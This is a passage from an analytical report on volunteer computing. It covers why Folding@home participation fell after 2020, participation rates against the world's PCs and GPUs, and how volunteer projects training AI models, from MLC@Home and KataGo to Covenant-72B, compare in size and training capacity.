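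The team's record also comes from a contest. Many members used their GPUs for PrimeGrid, a mathematics project, in the last week of December, then switched them to Folding@home for January. The team's weekly points more than doubled in the final week, when a second contest overlapped with the first. A few dozen enthusiasts with very fast hardware can evidently outproduce more than a thousand casual volunteers for a month, but their January total is well above what they contribute in a typical month.

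### Why volunteers left

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left. In mid-2020, a volunteer in the thread *Increasing not just number of donors, but also ACTIVE donors* suggested emailing inactive users to ask why they had stopped, and other volunteers replied with guesses. Most explanations are such forum opinions, though the timing of the decline makes some more plausible than others.

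Summer heat, a popular explanation in June 2020, cannot explain much of the exaFLOPS that had disappeared from the list by early July, because the machines that had supplied it had stopped by the middle of May. One contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!* expected up to half of the home PCs to stop until autumn, but cooler weather did not bring the volunteers back for long. By November 2021, there were about a quarter as many weekly users as at the end of May 2020. A patch for Intel processors could not have lowered the listed total either, because a slower machine counts the same as before. Another contributor had wondered about the patch, which had cut his own machine's output by more than a quarter.

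Electricity bills fit the dates better. Someone who joined in mid-March and paid monthly would have seen the cost in April. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 200-watt machine running nonstop would have added about $29 to the monthly bill. A site moderator blamed "first power bills" in June 2020, and a contributor to *Historical TFLOPS stats* did the same nearly five years later, but neither had data. In *6th annual fah challenge 2025* (2025), one of the heaviest contributors wrote that he planned to shut down most of his machines after receiving a bill for more than $1,000.

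Folding@home itself confirmed that its servers could not keep up with demand for work in the spring of 2020, when weekly users began to fall. A contributor to *How is our base of folders coming along?* believed that some users had left out of frustration, which is likely, though nobody has shown how many. Shortages returned in the early summer, when a long-serving contributor wrote that some volunteers' equipment was idle because the servers could not supply work fast enough.

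Fading urgency could explain why people kept leaving after the supply of work improved in May. One volunteer tried to interest media outlets in the project that summer and got no response. Folding@home's *2021 in review, and happy new year 2022* describes plans to move some of the project's effort from COVID-19 back to problems such as Alzheimer's disease. But fading urgency is hard to distinguish from the ordinary loss of interest that affects every project. SETI@home's newcomers left at a similar rate even though no emergency had ended.

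Some contributors also pointed to the easing of lockdowns. Universities and companies that had lent idle desktops would have needed them again once people returned to work, but there are no figures for how many machines they withdrew. The best-documented departure in 2020 was a very large account that seemed to be running on Amazon's cloud, with about 10,000 processors and GPUs by one contributor's estimate. A site administrator suggested that its owner might have scaled back as demand for its servers changed, while another volunteer thought that the account was short of GPU work.

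The loss of a single donor had contributed to a similar drop before. Around the start of 2014, the number of active clients shown on the project's front page fell from about 250,000 to under 190,000. Vijay Pande, then the project's director, confirmed in a discussion thread that about 30,000 of the lost processors had belonged to one company, whose donation had ended. He thought that many other volunteers were replacing several old computers with one fast GPU, as one contributor had just described doing.

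Pandemic-related reasons do not explain why participation ended up below its early-2020 level. The number of users was already falling before then, as the project's current director, Greg Bowman, told IPS News. He said people were moving to laptops, but total computing power was rising because the remaining users had more powerful machines. A contributor to *are the number of user falling?* made a similar point about laptops, which can overheat under constant load. He added that the gap in power use between an idle computer and a busy one had widened, which made running the software around the clock "a harder sell".

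## What share of the world's idle computers took part

In 2006, 2018 and 2020, roughly one PC in a thousand or fewer was doing volunteer computing at any one time. This participation rate is the number of active hosts divided by the installed base, or all the devices of a given kind in use. Both numbers are uncertain. Nobody can count the world's PCs directly, and analysts' estimates for the same period differ by a factor of two.

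The installed base also includes computers that were switched off, busy or under an employer's control. No source estimates how many PCs were on and idle, so the rates below are shares of all PCs. The share of idle computers that took part must have been higher.

### The rate in 2006, 2018 and 2020

Anderson and Fedak estimated in 2006 that about 1 million of the world's roughly 1 billion PCs, or 0.1%, were taking part in volunteer computing projects. Their figure for PCs was slightly too high. Daily Research News Online's *World PC Usage* (2005) gives 820 million for 2004 and forecasts 1 billion before the end of 2007, and the research firm Gartner announced the billionth only in June 2008, according to CIO Insight's *PCs* (2008). The number of hosts is less certain. Anderson and Fedak listed six pools with "a few hundred thousand each", which could add up to nearly 2 million, or less than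 1 million if many hosts worked for several pools. The true rate was probably between 0.05% and 0.2%.

For 2018, Anderson gives 700,000 active devices out of more than 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops, or 0.035%. The number of PCs was probably much too high. Anderson took it from a 2014 page on a general reference website, and it matches earlier forecasts. In 2008 Gartner forecast that the number of PCs would double to 2 billion by early 2014, while Forrester's *One Billion PCs In Use By The End Of 2008* predicted more than 2 billion by 2015.

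Those forecasts failed. Gartner (2014) reported that the installed base had been shrinking as people switched to tablets and smartphones. Gartner (2019) expected 1 billion PCs, about 80% of all those in use, to have moved to Windows 10 by the end of 2020. This implies a total of 1.25 billion, including office machines. ITCandor, a smaller firm, estimated only 881 million in *The PC market in 2019*. The 2018 rate rises to 0.056% with Gartner's total and to 0.08% with ITCandor's.

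The figure of 700,000 devices may also be out of date, since Anderson (2012) gave the same number six years earlier in a talk, *Volunteer Computing in the Next Decade*.

Zimmerman and colleagues' three-day count at Folding@home's peak in spring 2020 corresponds to between 615,000 and 895,000 computers, or 0.05–0.07% of 1.25 billion PCs. The usual figure, "over a million devices", would give 0.08%, but they don't specify how many of those devices were active at once, and their growth curve shows cumulative users. Washington University's cumulative total of 4 million computers would give 0.3%, which is about five times too high.

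Other projects, including those on BOINC, were also running that spring. There is no total for BOINC hosts at the time, but if there were half a million, the participation rate for all volunteer computing was about 0.1%, roughly the same as in 2006.

| Date | Pool | Active hosts | PCs in use | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | All projects | About 1 million | 0.9–1 billion | About 0.1% |
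| 2018 | All projects | 700,000 | 1.25 billion (Anderson: over 2 billion) | 0.056% (Anderson: 0.035%) |
| Spring 2020 | Folding@home | 615,000–895,000 | 1.25 billion | 0.05–0.07% |
| August 2026 | BOINC | 130,853 | 1.25 billion (assumed unchanged) | About 0.01% |

The rate for 2026 could be even lower. In his memoir *A brief history of BOINC* (2022, last updated April 2026), Anderson puts the number of volunteered computers at 60,000 and falling.

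Folding@home's peak share was also small when measured against other counts of devices. Gartner (2021) estimated that 522 million desktop PCs were in use in 2020. If every Folding@home host at the peak was a desktop, 0.12–0.17% of the world's desktops took part. Gartner also expected 6.2 billion PCs, tablets and mobile phones to be in use in 2021, and the hosts at Folding@home's peak equaled about 0.01% of those.

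### The share of computing power

Volunteers supplied 93 petaFLOPS of computing power in 2018, about 0.002% (one part in 65,000) of Anderson's figure of 6,000 exaFLOPS for all consumer PCs. By his figures, their share of devices was more than 20 times as large.

The volunteered devices delivered an average of 0.13 teraFLOPS each, while Anderson's estimate for all the world's PCs works out to 3 teraFLOPS each, even though Anderson describes the volunteers' machines as mostly modern and high-end. The main reason for the gap is that the volunteers' 93 petaFLOPS is an average of what their machines delivered, including the hours when they were off, whereas the worldwide 6,000 exaFLOPS is what 2 billion PCs would deliver if every one ran nonstop at the theoretical maximum speed of a new model.

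In 2006, SETI@home's hosts delivered 18% of their benchmark speed after losses from idle hours, duplicate work and slow programs. A similar loss in 2018 would explain a factor of five to six, leaving a factor of about four unexplained.

Underused GPUs probably explain much of the rest. The volunteers' ordinary processors had a combined speed of about 12 petaFLOPS, so GPUs must have supplied at least 81 petaFLOPS. That averages about 0.15 teraFLOPS for each of the 560,000 GPUs that Anderson counted, less than a tenth of the speed that Folding@home assumed for a GPU in 2020. Many of these GPUs must have been slow, or idle most of the time. Some projects had programs only for ordinary processors.

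The estimate of 6,000 exaFLOPS is also too high. A PC generally needs a discrete GPU (a graphics chip separate from the main processor) to reach 3 teraFLOPS. Dow's *GPU shipments soar once more in Q4* forecast in early 2021 that only 21% of PCs would have a discrete GPU within five years. If 21% of 1.25 billion PCs ran at 3 teraFLOPS, their total would be about 790 exaFLOPS. Using this total, which leaves out the weaker graphics in the other PCs, would raise the volunteers' share to about 0.01%.

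Earlier estimates were lower still. According to the abstract of a US National Science Foundation grant for BOINC, reproduced on Grantome, a billion PCs with GPUs would have a combined capacity of roughly 100 exaFLOPS by 2015. Anderson's figure three years later is 60 times as large, for only twice as many PCs. The share of computing power is therefore much less certain than the share of devices, and 0.002% is probably too low.

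### The share of capable GPUs

GPUs supplied more than 90% of Folding@home's computing power in 2020, so the share of the world's powerful GPUs that took part matters more than the share of PCs. Nobody publishes a reliable count of such GPUs, but sales give a rough idea.

Dow's *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market* forecast that annual sales of graphics boards would grow by 0.3% a year from 2020 to reach 43 million in 2025, which implies about 42 million in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *2020 GPU Sales Failed to Impress, Despite Record Demand* gives a consistent figure of roughly 11 million desktop cards sold in the last quarter of 2020. If a board stays in use for four years, about 170 million were in use, not counting the many laptops with discrete GPUs. Applying Dow's 21% to all 1.25 billion PCs gives about 260 million, although the share had not yet reached that level in 2020.

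At the peak, Folding@home's three-day count was about 280,000 GPUs, or 0.11–0.16% of the total. This was about twice its share of all PCs, as expected after Nvidia's appeal to gamers. The share of home GPUs was lower, because the 280,000 included data-center hardware. The website's 50-day count for 25 March, 435,563 GPUs, would raise the overall share to 0.17–0.26%.

Sales have changed little since. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives 11.5 million boards for the last quarter of 2025. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026 and 11.2 million for the third. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts the second quarter 10% above the first, so the first must have been about 11.4 million. The four quarters total nearly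 47 million boards, and four years at that rate would put about 186 million in use.

Published forecasts of the installed base are not far from this, but inconsistent with each other. GraphicSpeak's *JPR* (2025) forecasts that the market will shrink by 0.7% a year and the installed base will reach 152 million boards by 2029. The same research firm's next quarterly report forecast a much faster decline of 5.9% a year, but a larger installed base of 172 million. The firm's latest forecast, in Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026), is a decline of 9.1% a year to 2028. NVIDIA (2025) reports that more than 200 million gamers and creators use its GeForce GPUs, but this counts people and probably includes laptop owners. A range of 150 million to 200 million capable GPUs is therefore reasonable for 2025–2026, though the true number could be higher.

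| Date | GPUs taking part | Capable GPUs in use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020, Folding@home's peak | 280,000 | 170–260 million | 0.11–0.16% |
| October 2025, Folding@home | About 6,500 | 150–200 million | 0.003–0.004% |
| 2025–2026, Folding@home plus one GPU for every BOINC host | About 137,000 | 150–200 million | 0.07–0.09% |

The last row is a deliberately high estimate, since many BOINC hosts have no powerful GPU or don't use it for BOINC. If only Einstein@Home's roughly 31,000 hosts each contributed one powerful GPU, the combined share would be about 0.02%.

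### Testing the projection of hundreds of exaFLOPS

Anderson called his 180 to 360 exaFLOPS the near-term potential of volunteer computing, not strictly a forecast. It depends on every PC owner hearing of the idea and 5–10% of them taking part.

The projection of hundreds of exaFLOPS is too high even if everyone hears of volunteer computing. The same method gives 1.26 exaFLOPS for the 700,000 devices taking part in 2018 (at 3 teraFLOPS each, available 60% of the time), but they delivered 0.093, about 1/14 as much. If 5–10% of 2 billion PCs had joined and each had delivered as much as the existing volunteers' devices, the total would have been 13 to 27 exaFLOPS. With Gartner's figure of 1.25 billion PCs, it would have been 8 to 17 exaFLOPS, which is still about 90 to 180 times what volunteers were supplying.

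The projection also assumes that everyone who joins stays active permanently. A 5% share of 1.25 billion PCs would require 62.5 million active hosts at any given time. If each stayed for about 230 days, as SETI@home's did on average, nearly 100 million computers, or 8% of all PCs, would have to join every year. In his 2012 talk, Anderson put the average stay at only about 100 days, which would more than double the number of new computers needed each year.

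The share of owners who have ever joined can be much larger than the share active at a time. At most 4.4% of PlayStation 3 consoles had ever run Folding@home, and less than 0.2% were active. If the ratio were the same for PCs and 5–10% of owners joined at some point, only 0.2–0.4% of PCs would be active at a time. The 5% may measure intent rather than participation, since Anderson recalls in his memoir that about 5% of the students in one of the studies he cites said they would definitely run BOINC.

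Anderson's earlier expectations were also much too high. In 2006 he and Fedak wrote that the participation rate of 0.1% could increase "by one or two orders of magnitude", to between 1% and 10%, as projects covered more areas of science and marketed themselves better. In 2012 he suggested, with a question mark, that 50 million hosts might take part within five years. He calculated that they would supply 1,000 exaFLOPS if each had 20 teraFLOPS of GPU power.

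| Date | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Participation could rise from 0.1% to 1–10% | About 0.06% in 2018 and 0.01% in 2026 |
| 2012 | 50 million hosts and about 1,000 exaFLOPS in five years | 700,000 hosts and 0.093 exaFLOPS in 2018 |
| 2018 | Near-term potential of 180–360 exaFLOPS | About 0.04 exaFLOPS in 2025–2026 |

The figure for 2025–2026 adds BOINC's 15.2 petaFLOPS to Folding@home's 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOPS. In the 2012 projection, the number of hosts was about 70 times too high and the computing power per host about 150 times too high. Even if 50 million people had joined, their computers would have supplied far less than 1,000 exaFLOPS.

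Anderson made a more accurate prediction in *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing*, an undated talk from when BOINC had 600,000 computers. He called volunteer computing "a plausible near-term path" to one exaFLOPS. Folding@home reached that speed in 2020, but only with the surge of volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and only when measured in x86-equivalent FLOPS.

### Would advertising have made the difference?

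Anderson says participation was low because nobody ever paid to tell the public about volunteer computing. "We have no budget for doing so," he told Inverse, adding that neither BOINC nor SETI@home had ever advertised. He thinks people need to hear about it repeatedly, ideally every year or so, and that recruiting tens of millions of volunteers would have taken a massive publicity campaign.

Anderson describes several attempts to get publicity for BOINC. He asked the National Science Foundation, which was already paying for BOINC's development, to publicize it and to help create public-service advertisements for print, television and radio. The foundation's publicity staff were interested at first but had lost interest by the time he met them in Washington, and he concluded that somebody more senior had vetoed the idea. Berkeley's press office had helped to promote SETI@home but did not want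 to promote BOINC. IBM assigned a publicist to BOINC's launch on Android phones, which led to a single story in a financial news outlet.

If he is right, past participation rates show how many people join a project they have barely heard of, and they set no upper limit on what a well-funded campaign could achieve. SETI@home's early success supports this, because its launch received worldwide coverage that its team had done nothing to arrange. The project peaked at about a million active participants, when the world had fewer PCs than the 820 million it had in 2004. SETI@home alone therefore had a participation rate of more than 0.12%, higher than Folding@home's in 2020.

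The pandemic gave Folding@home an urgent cause, an appeal from Nvidia and more publicity than most campaigns could buy, yet its participation rate peaked at 0.05–0.07%. If 5–10% of the people who heard about it had been taking part at the peak, its audience would have been only about 0.5–1.4% of PC owners. Nobody measured the audience, but it was probably much larger than that. However, some people may have left before the peak because there wasn't enough work for their computers.

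The evidence from deals with manufacturers is inconclusive. Sony installed BOINC on its laptops and let buyers opt in during setup, which brought World Community Grid about 40,000 computers for a while, but Anderson doubts that Sony promoted it. The phone maker HTC planned a similar offer during setup of its flagship phone, but lost interest when a rival Samsung phone cut into its sales.

Publicity also can't help if people hear about the software and decide against it. When SETI@home moved to BOINC, its volunteer base fell from about 600,000 to about 300,000, by Anderson's estimate, partly because existing volunteers disliked how complicated the new software was. Anderson had assumed that most people would run BOINC if they knew about it. He now thinks that the heat and fan noise, the higher electricity bill and the perceived security risk can outweigh the reasons to take part.

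A good campaign might well have brought in several million more computers, but it would have had to attract and keep 70 to 100 times as many as Folding@home had at its 2020 peak to reach even 5% of the world's PCs.

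## How many volunteers have joined AI training projects

Unpaid volunteers have trained AI models on their own computers since at least 2017, but in far smaller numbers than joined SETI@home or Folding@home. The largest such project with a published count is MLC@Home, which had about 3,300 active computers, roughly 1% of SETI@home's number in 2006. Projects that train one large language model over the internet have typically had at most a few dozen participants at a time. They mostly used data-center hardware, and the organizers usually paid them or chose them in advance.

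### MLC@Home

A few BOINC projects have trained neural networks. *Large Scale Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Volunteer Computing* (2017) describes an early attempt with a type of network often used to recognize images. BOINC programs had to be in C++, which ruled out the popular training software of the time. A volunteer's computer that shut down partway through also had to resume with exactly the same numbers, because tiny differences can grow into completely different results.

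John Clemens, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, launched MLC@Home in July 2020 to build a large collection of tiny neural networks rather than one powerful model. With enough of them, he could test whether a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, reveal what data it learned from and whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it.

Each host trained a whole network by itself. It downloaded the training data, worked until the network's error fell below a set threshold, and uploaded the result for the server to check (Clemens 2021, *MLDS*). Hosts never needed to contact one another, so the training was distributed as ordinary work units. The networks in the first two datasets had 4,364 parameters each, and those in the third had 136,846.

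By April 2021, more than 2,200 volunteers had contributed to MLC@Home, using over 8,000 computers. On its first anniversary that July, the project reported cumulative totals of more than 2,500 volunteers, 9,200 computers, 3.4 million completed work units and 1.1 million trained networks. A table from the project lists 2,472 active computers running Windows and 792 running Linux. The table includes Windows 11, so it dates from October 2021 or later, but the cutoff for counting a computer as active is not given. If volunteers still averaged between three and four computers each, about 900 people owned the active ones.

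MLC@Home had enough volunteers but sometimes too little work for them. In the summer of 2021, it ran out of work units several times. The following year, it announced that volunteers were finishing new batches within days and filling the server's disks, and that work would be irregular while the team analyzed the results. The team expected to lose some volunteers. One, who had joined that January, asked how to delete his account because he wanted projects with constant work. Another added a graphics card that was sitting idle.

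MLC@Home stopped in October 2022, after its volunteers completed datasets totaling 1.85 million networks. BOINC Projects' *MLC@Home* reports that Clemens had trouble finding researchers with new experiments to run, and that some small image networks were quick enough to train without volunteers. In August 2025, MLC@Home permanently closed the BOINC side of its site, saying there had been "no interest in continuing" it.

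### Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo

The best-known volunteer AI projects build programs that play board games. They copy a method that Google DeepMind published in 2017, in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (2018) reports that DeepMind's chess program needed 44 million self-play games and describes generating them as the hard part.

Volunteers' computers supply the training data. Each one downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and uploads the records. A central server then trains a better network on those records and sends it out for the next round.

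Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released the Go program Leela Zero in October 2017. To join, volunteers with a suitable PC only had to download a file, unzip it and start one program. According to the project's instructions, they needed a discrete graphics card, and a PC with an older processor and no such card was probably no use.

By July 2020 Leela Zero had fewer than 50 clients, according to the forum thread *Leela Zero has less and less people helping to train* (2020). They were producing 2,500 to 3,500 games a day, roughly 85% below the project's average of about 22,000 a day over its first 20 million games, which took about two and a half years.

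People in the thread thought that Leela Zero had achieved its goal. Pascutto had wanted to stop the run the year before, but some volunteers wanted to match the 30 million games of DeepMind's version. KataGo, a newer Go program, was also attracting users with features such as support for handicap games. One contributor had left his PC running at night for a couple of years to make games for Leela Zero, but by 2020 he used only KataGo. The same username appears among KataGo's busiest contributors in the fall of 2026.

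KataGo publishes unusually clear statistics. Its early training used private cloud machines, paid for partly by sponsors according to the project, and its public run began in November 2020. By the fall of 2026, 1,520 users had contributed 106 million training games. Of those users, 62 had contributed in the past week and 31 in the past 24 hours. For every user active that week, about 24 others had contributed earlier but not that week, almost exactly the ratio for PlayStation 3 consoles at Folding@home in February 2010.

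An earlier copy of KataGo's statistics shows 1,092 users in total and 43 in the past week. Between the two copies, weekly users rose by 44%, to 62, while games per week tripled, from about 132,000 to 408,000. If the weekly count has been between 43 and 62 throughout the run, the average user has stayed for two or three months.

A few people produce most of the games. In the week covered by the later statistics, one user supplied 38% of them, the top two supplied just over half, and the top five supplied 73%.

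Leela Chess Zero, which began in January 2018, is much more productive. By June 2025 it had generated more than 2.5 billion games and was adding about a million a day. At KataGo's output per user, a million games a day would take between 500 and 1,100 people. The true number is probably lower, because chess games are shorter than Go games and probably need less computing. Some of the hardware was also in the cloud rather than in people's homes. The project published a ten-minute guide to running the client there, and early volunteers could use free GPUs from Google.

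### Games and gradients

Self-play, like SETI@home's signal analysis, can be split into independent pieces. No game depends on another still in progress, so a slow computer can contribute a few games a day, and if a computer drops out, the project loses only that computer's unfinished games. MLC@Home's tiny networks can also be trained independently. The million networks in its third dataset have 137 billion parameters in total, as many as a large language model, but they can't be combined into one.

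When many machines train a single model, each uses its own share of the data to calculate a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every parameter. The machines must then combine their gradients so they all continue from the same updated model. Each exchange involves data for the whole model, and a slow or missing machine can hold up the others.

The best-documented volunteer project of this kind produced sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other volunteers contributed time on 91 devices over eight days. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active at once, depending on the time of day. The median device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time, although some participants exceeded 200 hours by using several devices.

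The run finished 1.8 times as fast as the team's comparison run on eight V100s, a type of data-center GPU. On two tests of Bengali, sahajBERT, with only 17 million parameters, performed about as well as a model with more than 30 times as many. The team had chosen a design that reuses the same parameters in many layers, which keeps the gradients small, but the average volunteer device still used 6.95 gigabytes of network traffic an hour. That is comparable to high-quality video streaming, and more than 100,000 times the hourly traffic of the ideal Folding@home work unit that Larson and colleagues described.

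sahajBERT's volunteers were unpaid, but they are weak evidence of how many home computers the public would lend. The team admitted only people on an approved list. Its launch message told them how to join with free GPUs on Colab and Kaggle, two online services owned by Google, and promised a way to use their own GPUs later. The team also added 16 rented cloud GPUs. Much of the computing therefore came from data centers, and the volunteers' main contribution was to keep the sessions running.

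### Training large models over the internet

Since 2024, several companies have trained much larger models on machines in different parts of the world. To reduce communication, they have each participant train separately for many steps before sharing a compressed summary of its changes to the model.

In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter language model. The run used up to 14 nodes at a time, with 112 H100 data-center GPUs between them. The organizers approved every participant. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank 26 companies and individuals who "generously provided compute resources". These contributors include the AI model host Hugging Face, the research firm SemiAnalysis, and many people identified only by username.

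INTELLECT-1's successor, INTELLECT-2, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Generating the attempts resembles self-play and can happen separately from the training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) credits 18 compute contributors. Eight had also contributed to INTELLECT-1, and two other usernames closely match the names of INTELLECT-1's first two authors, so the second run relied heavily on people who already knew the company. The two lists contain 36 different names in all.

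Psyche, a network created by the AI company Nous Research, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as another run with approved participants but doesn't give their number.

Anyone with suitable hardware could help train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from the team behind the Templar training network. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At least 70 participants contributed over the run. An average of 24.4 submitted updates at any given time, and the system used updates from an average of 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a minimum because an identity on the network can change hands, though one operator could also have controlled several identities.

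Each participant needed at least eight B200s, among Nvidia's most powerful data-center GPUs, so an average of at least 135 GPUs contributed to each update. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. A program tested their updates on small samples of data, ranked them and combined up to 20 of the best. Because of this cap, the number of participants mostly reflects how many the system was designed to use. The system kept slightly more people active than it needed so that it could replace anyone who left.

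In the Covenant-72B training run, participants trained for 20 minutes, then exchanged updates that had been compressed 146-fold. Each update was still about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 contributors, every participant had to download nearly 40 gigabytes per round. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second for each node. Downloading 40 gigabytes at that speed would take more than ten minutes, so the limit probably applied to each of a node's eight GPUs rather than to the whole node.

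### Which projects are evidence about volunteers

Only MLC@Home and the three game projects were both unpaid and open to the public, so only their participant counts indicate how many people will lend a computer without pay. The other projects either paid people for the use of their computers or were limited to people a company invited.

| Project and date | Participants | Hardware | Who could join | Paid |
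|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLC@Home, 2020–2022 | Over 2,500 by July 2021; about 3,300 computers active later | Mostly ordinary PCs | Anyone | No |
| Leela Zero, July 2020 | Fewer than 50 clients | PCs with graphics cards | Anyone | No |
| Leela Chess Zero, 2025 | Perhaps several hundred active (estimate) | Home and cloud GPUs | Anyone | No |
| KataGo, fall 2026 | 1,520 ever; 62 in the past week | Home GPUs and remote servers | Anyone | No |
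| sahajBERT, 2021 | 40 people, 91 devices | Free cloud GPUs and some home GPUs | Approved people | No |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 26 credited; up to 14 nodes at once | 112 H100s at the peak | Approved people and companies | Apparently not |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 18 credited | – | – | – |
| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | – | – | Approved participants | – |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | At least 70; about 24 active at once | At least eight B200s each | Anyone with the hardware | Yes |

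Among the large runs, INTELLECT-1 comes closest to volunteering, since its participants seem to have donated their computing. But the GPUs they contributed were in data centers, and some participants were AI companies with an interest in the result, so the run is better evidence of what a small professional community will sponsor than of what the public will donate. Covenant-72B paid its participants, so it is evidence about paid suppliers rather than volunteers.

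### Compared with SETI@home and Folding@home

SETI@home had 144,779 active hosts in its last month, about 44 times as many as MLC@Home. Folding@home had at least 615,000 at its 2020 peak, nearly 190 times as many as MLC@Home. The gap in total participants is wider. About 2,500 people had joined MLC@Home after a year, compared with 5.2 million who had taken part in SETI@home over a longer period.

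Researchers who proposed training AI on volunteers' computers envisioned pools as large as those of the older projects. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (2020) noted that successful projects such as Folding@home could have more than 100,000 active participants. *Distributed Deep Learning Using Volunteer Computing-Like Paradigm* (2021) credited BOINC with 791,000 volunteer computers, although the commonly cited total for November 2021 is about 136,000.

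MLC@Home was a reasonable size for a BOINC project of its time. Its 3,300 active computers were about 2.4% of BOINC's November 2021 total, and nearly twice as many as GPUGRID has now. It seems to have attracted a normal share of existing BOINC users, but few people from outside.

### Why the numbers are so small

Ease of installation cannot explain MLC@Home's size, because volunteers used the same BOINC client as SETI@home and only had to pick a different project from a menu. Hardware and electricity don't explain it either, since its programs ran on ordinary processors and one volunteer called it a good summer project because it used so little power. Installation may have mattered more for KataGo, whose volunteers must create an account and verify an email address, then either set up a separate Go program or edit a configuration file. KataGo also stops accepting games from old versions,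 so volunteers who don't update the software eventually drop out.

Almost no household has the hardware for a run like Covenant-72B, but hardware requirements limit participation much less in the game projects. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so a project that requires a graphics card can still draw on a large pool.

Electricity costs are a poor explanation for the gap in participation between AI and scientific projects, because a busy graphics card costs the same to run for either. Diskin and colleagues estimate that an AI project volunteer would pay $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet traffic. Running Folding@home nonstop on a PC adds about $30 a month to an electricity bill.

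A project's cause probably affects participation more than ease of installation or running costs. Folding@home grew about twentyfold in early 2020, when it began studying COVID-19 and received far more publicity, though it had become no easier to install or cheaper to run. None of the AI projects had a comparable emergency to address. Reproducing a DeepMind result appeals mainly to programmers and keen players, and Go players can download the finished program for free without contributing.

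The projects also had limited need for more volunteers. MLC@Home ran short of work and then of experiments, Leela Zero's founder considered the job done, and Covenant-72B had 20 places. Their participant numbers therefore don't show how many volunteers an AI project could attract with a popular goal, plenty of work for home computers and a large publicity campaign. Diskin and colleagues call the best way to recruit volunteers for joint training an open question, and think the answer will depend partly on how much people want the model being trained.

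## How much AI training the observed participation could supply

If Folding@home had as many GPUs as at its 2020 peak, but all were current mid-range gaming cards, they could do roughly 6 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP of AI training in 100 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Folding@home's much smaller pool of late 2025 could do at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The ranges are wide because nobody has trained a large model on hundreds of thousands of home computers, so some of the efficiency losses are guesses.

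### Computing power before losses

The estimate starts with the number of devices multiplied by their speed and by the length of the training run, which is 8.64 million seconds for a 100-day run.

Zimmerman and colleagues counted 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores in Folding@home at its 2020 peak. At the project's standard native speeds, the GPUs supply 0.47 exaFLOPS and the cores 0.06, a total of 0.53 exaFLOPS. Over 100 days, that comes to 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The x86-equivalent figure would be about twice as high because it counts a complex operation as more than one FLOP, but that method doesn't suit training, which consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions.

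In October 2025, Folding@home's website listed 12.9 native petaFLOPS. Over 100 days, that is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Both figures assume the speed of an old GPU. Nvidia's RTX 5060 and 5060 Ti, mid-range gaming cards from 2025, have theoretical maximum speeds of about 38 and 47 teraFLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40 teraFLOPS each, 280,000 such cards would together run at 11.2 exaFLOPS and perform 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 24 times what Folding@home's formula gives for the same number of GPUs, although part of the increase comes from the less precise arithmetic.

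### What training would lose

Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the GPU stores a gradient and some running averages alongside each parameter. A card with 8 gigabytes can therefore train a model of about 500 million parameters by itself, and a card with 16 gigabytes can train one of about a billion, a tenth of INTELLECT-1's 10 billion.

Splitting one model among many cards gets around this limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the company Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on a volunteer network. The high estimate assumes splitting works well enough for every card to take part. The low estimate assumes only 16-gigabyte cards are useful and half the volunteers have one.

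**Upload speed.** A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. In the simplest kind of joint training, every participant exchanges a full set of gradients after each step. Epoch AI calculates that each exchange would take eight days over such a connection for DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last 5,000 years.

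To avoid this, a method called DiLoCo lets each participant take up to 500 training steps alone before exchanging updates, with only a small loss of quality. INTELLECT-1's participants took 100 steps at a time and sent 8 bits per parameter instead of 32. They computed for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, so they were computing 84% of the time.

INTELLECT-1 ran in data centers with fast connections. At 60 megabits per second, sending and receiving 10 gigabytes each way would take about 44 minutes. A participant that computed for 38 minutes between exchanges would therefore be computing 46% of the time. The low estimate assumes 45%. The high estimate assumes 95%, because newer methods can send part of an update while the GPU continues computing.

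Splitting a model creates more traffic, because the cards that hold its parts must pass intermediate results to one another for every batch of data. This is less of a problem for larger models, since widening a layer increases the computation faster than the traffic. Pluralis has also compressed these results up to 100-fold.

**Offline hours.** Volunteers' desktops have typically been available 60–68% of the time. The high estimate uses 65%. The low estimate uses 40%, assuming that many owners of gaming cards would play games in the evening and switch the computer off overnight.

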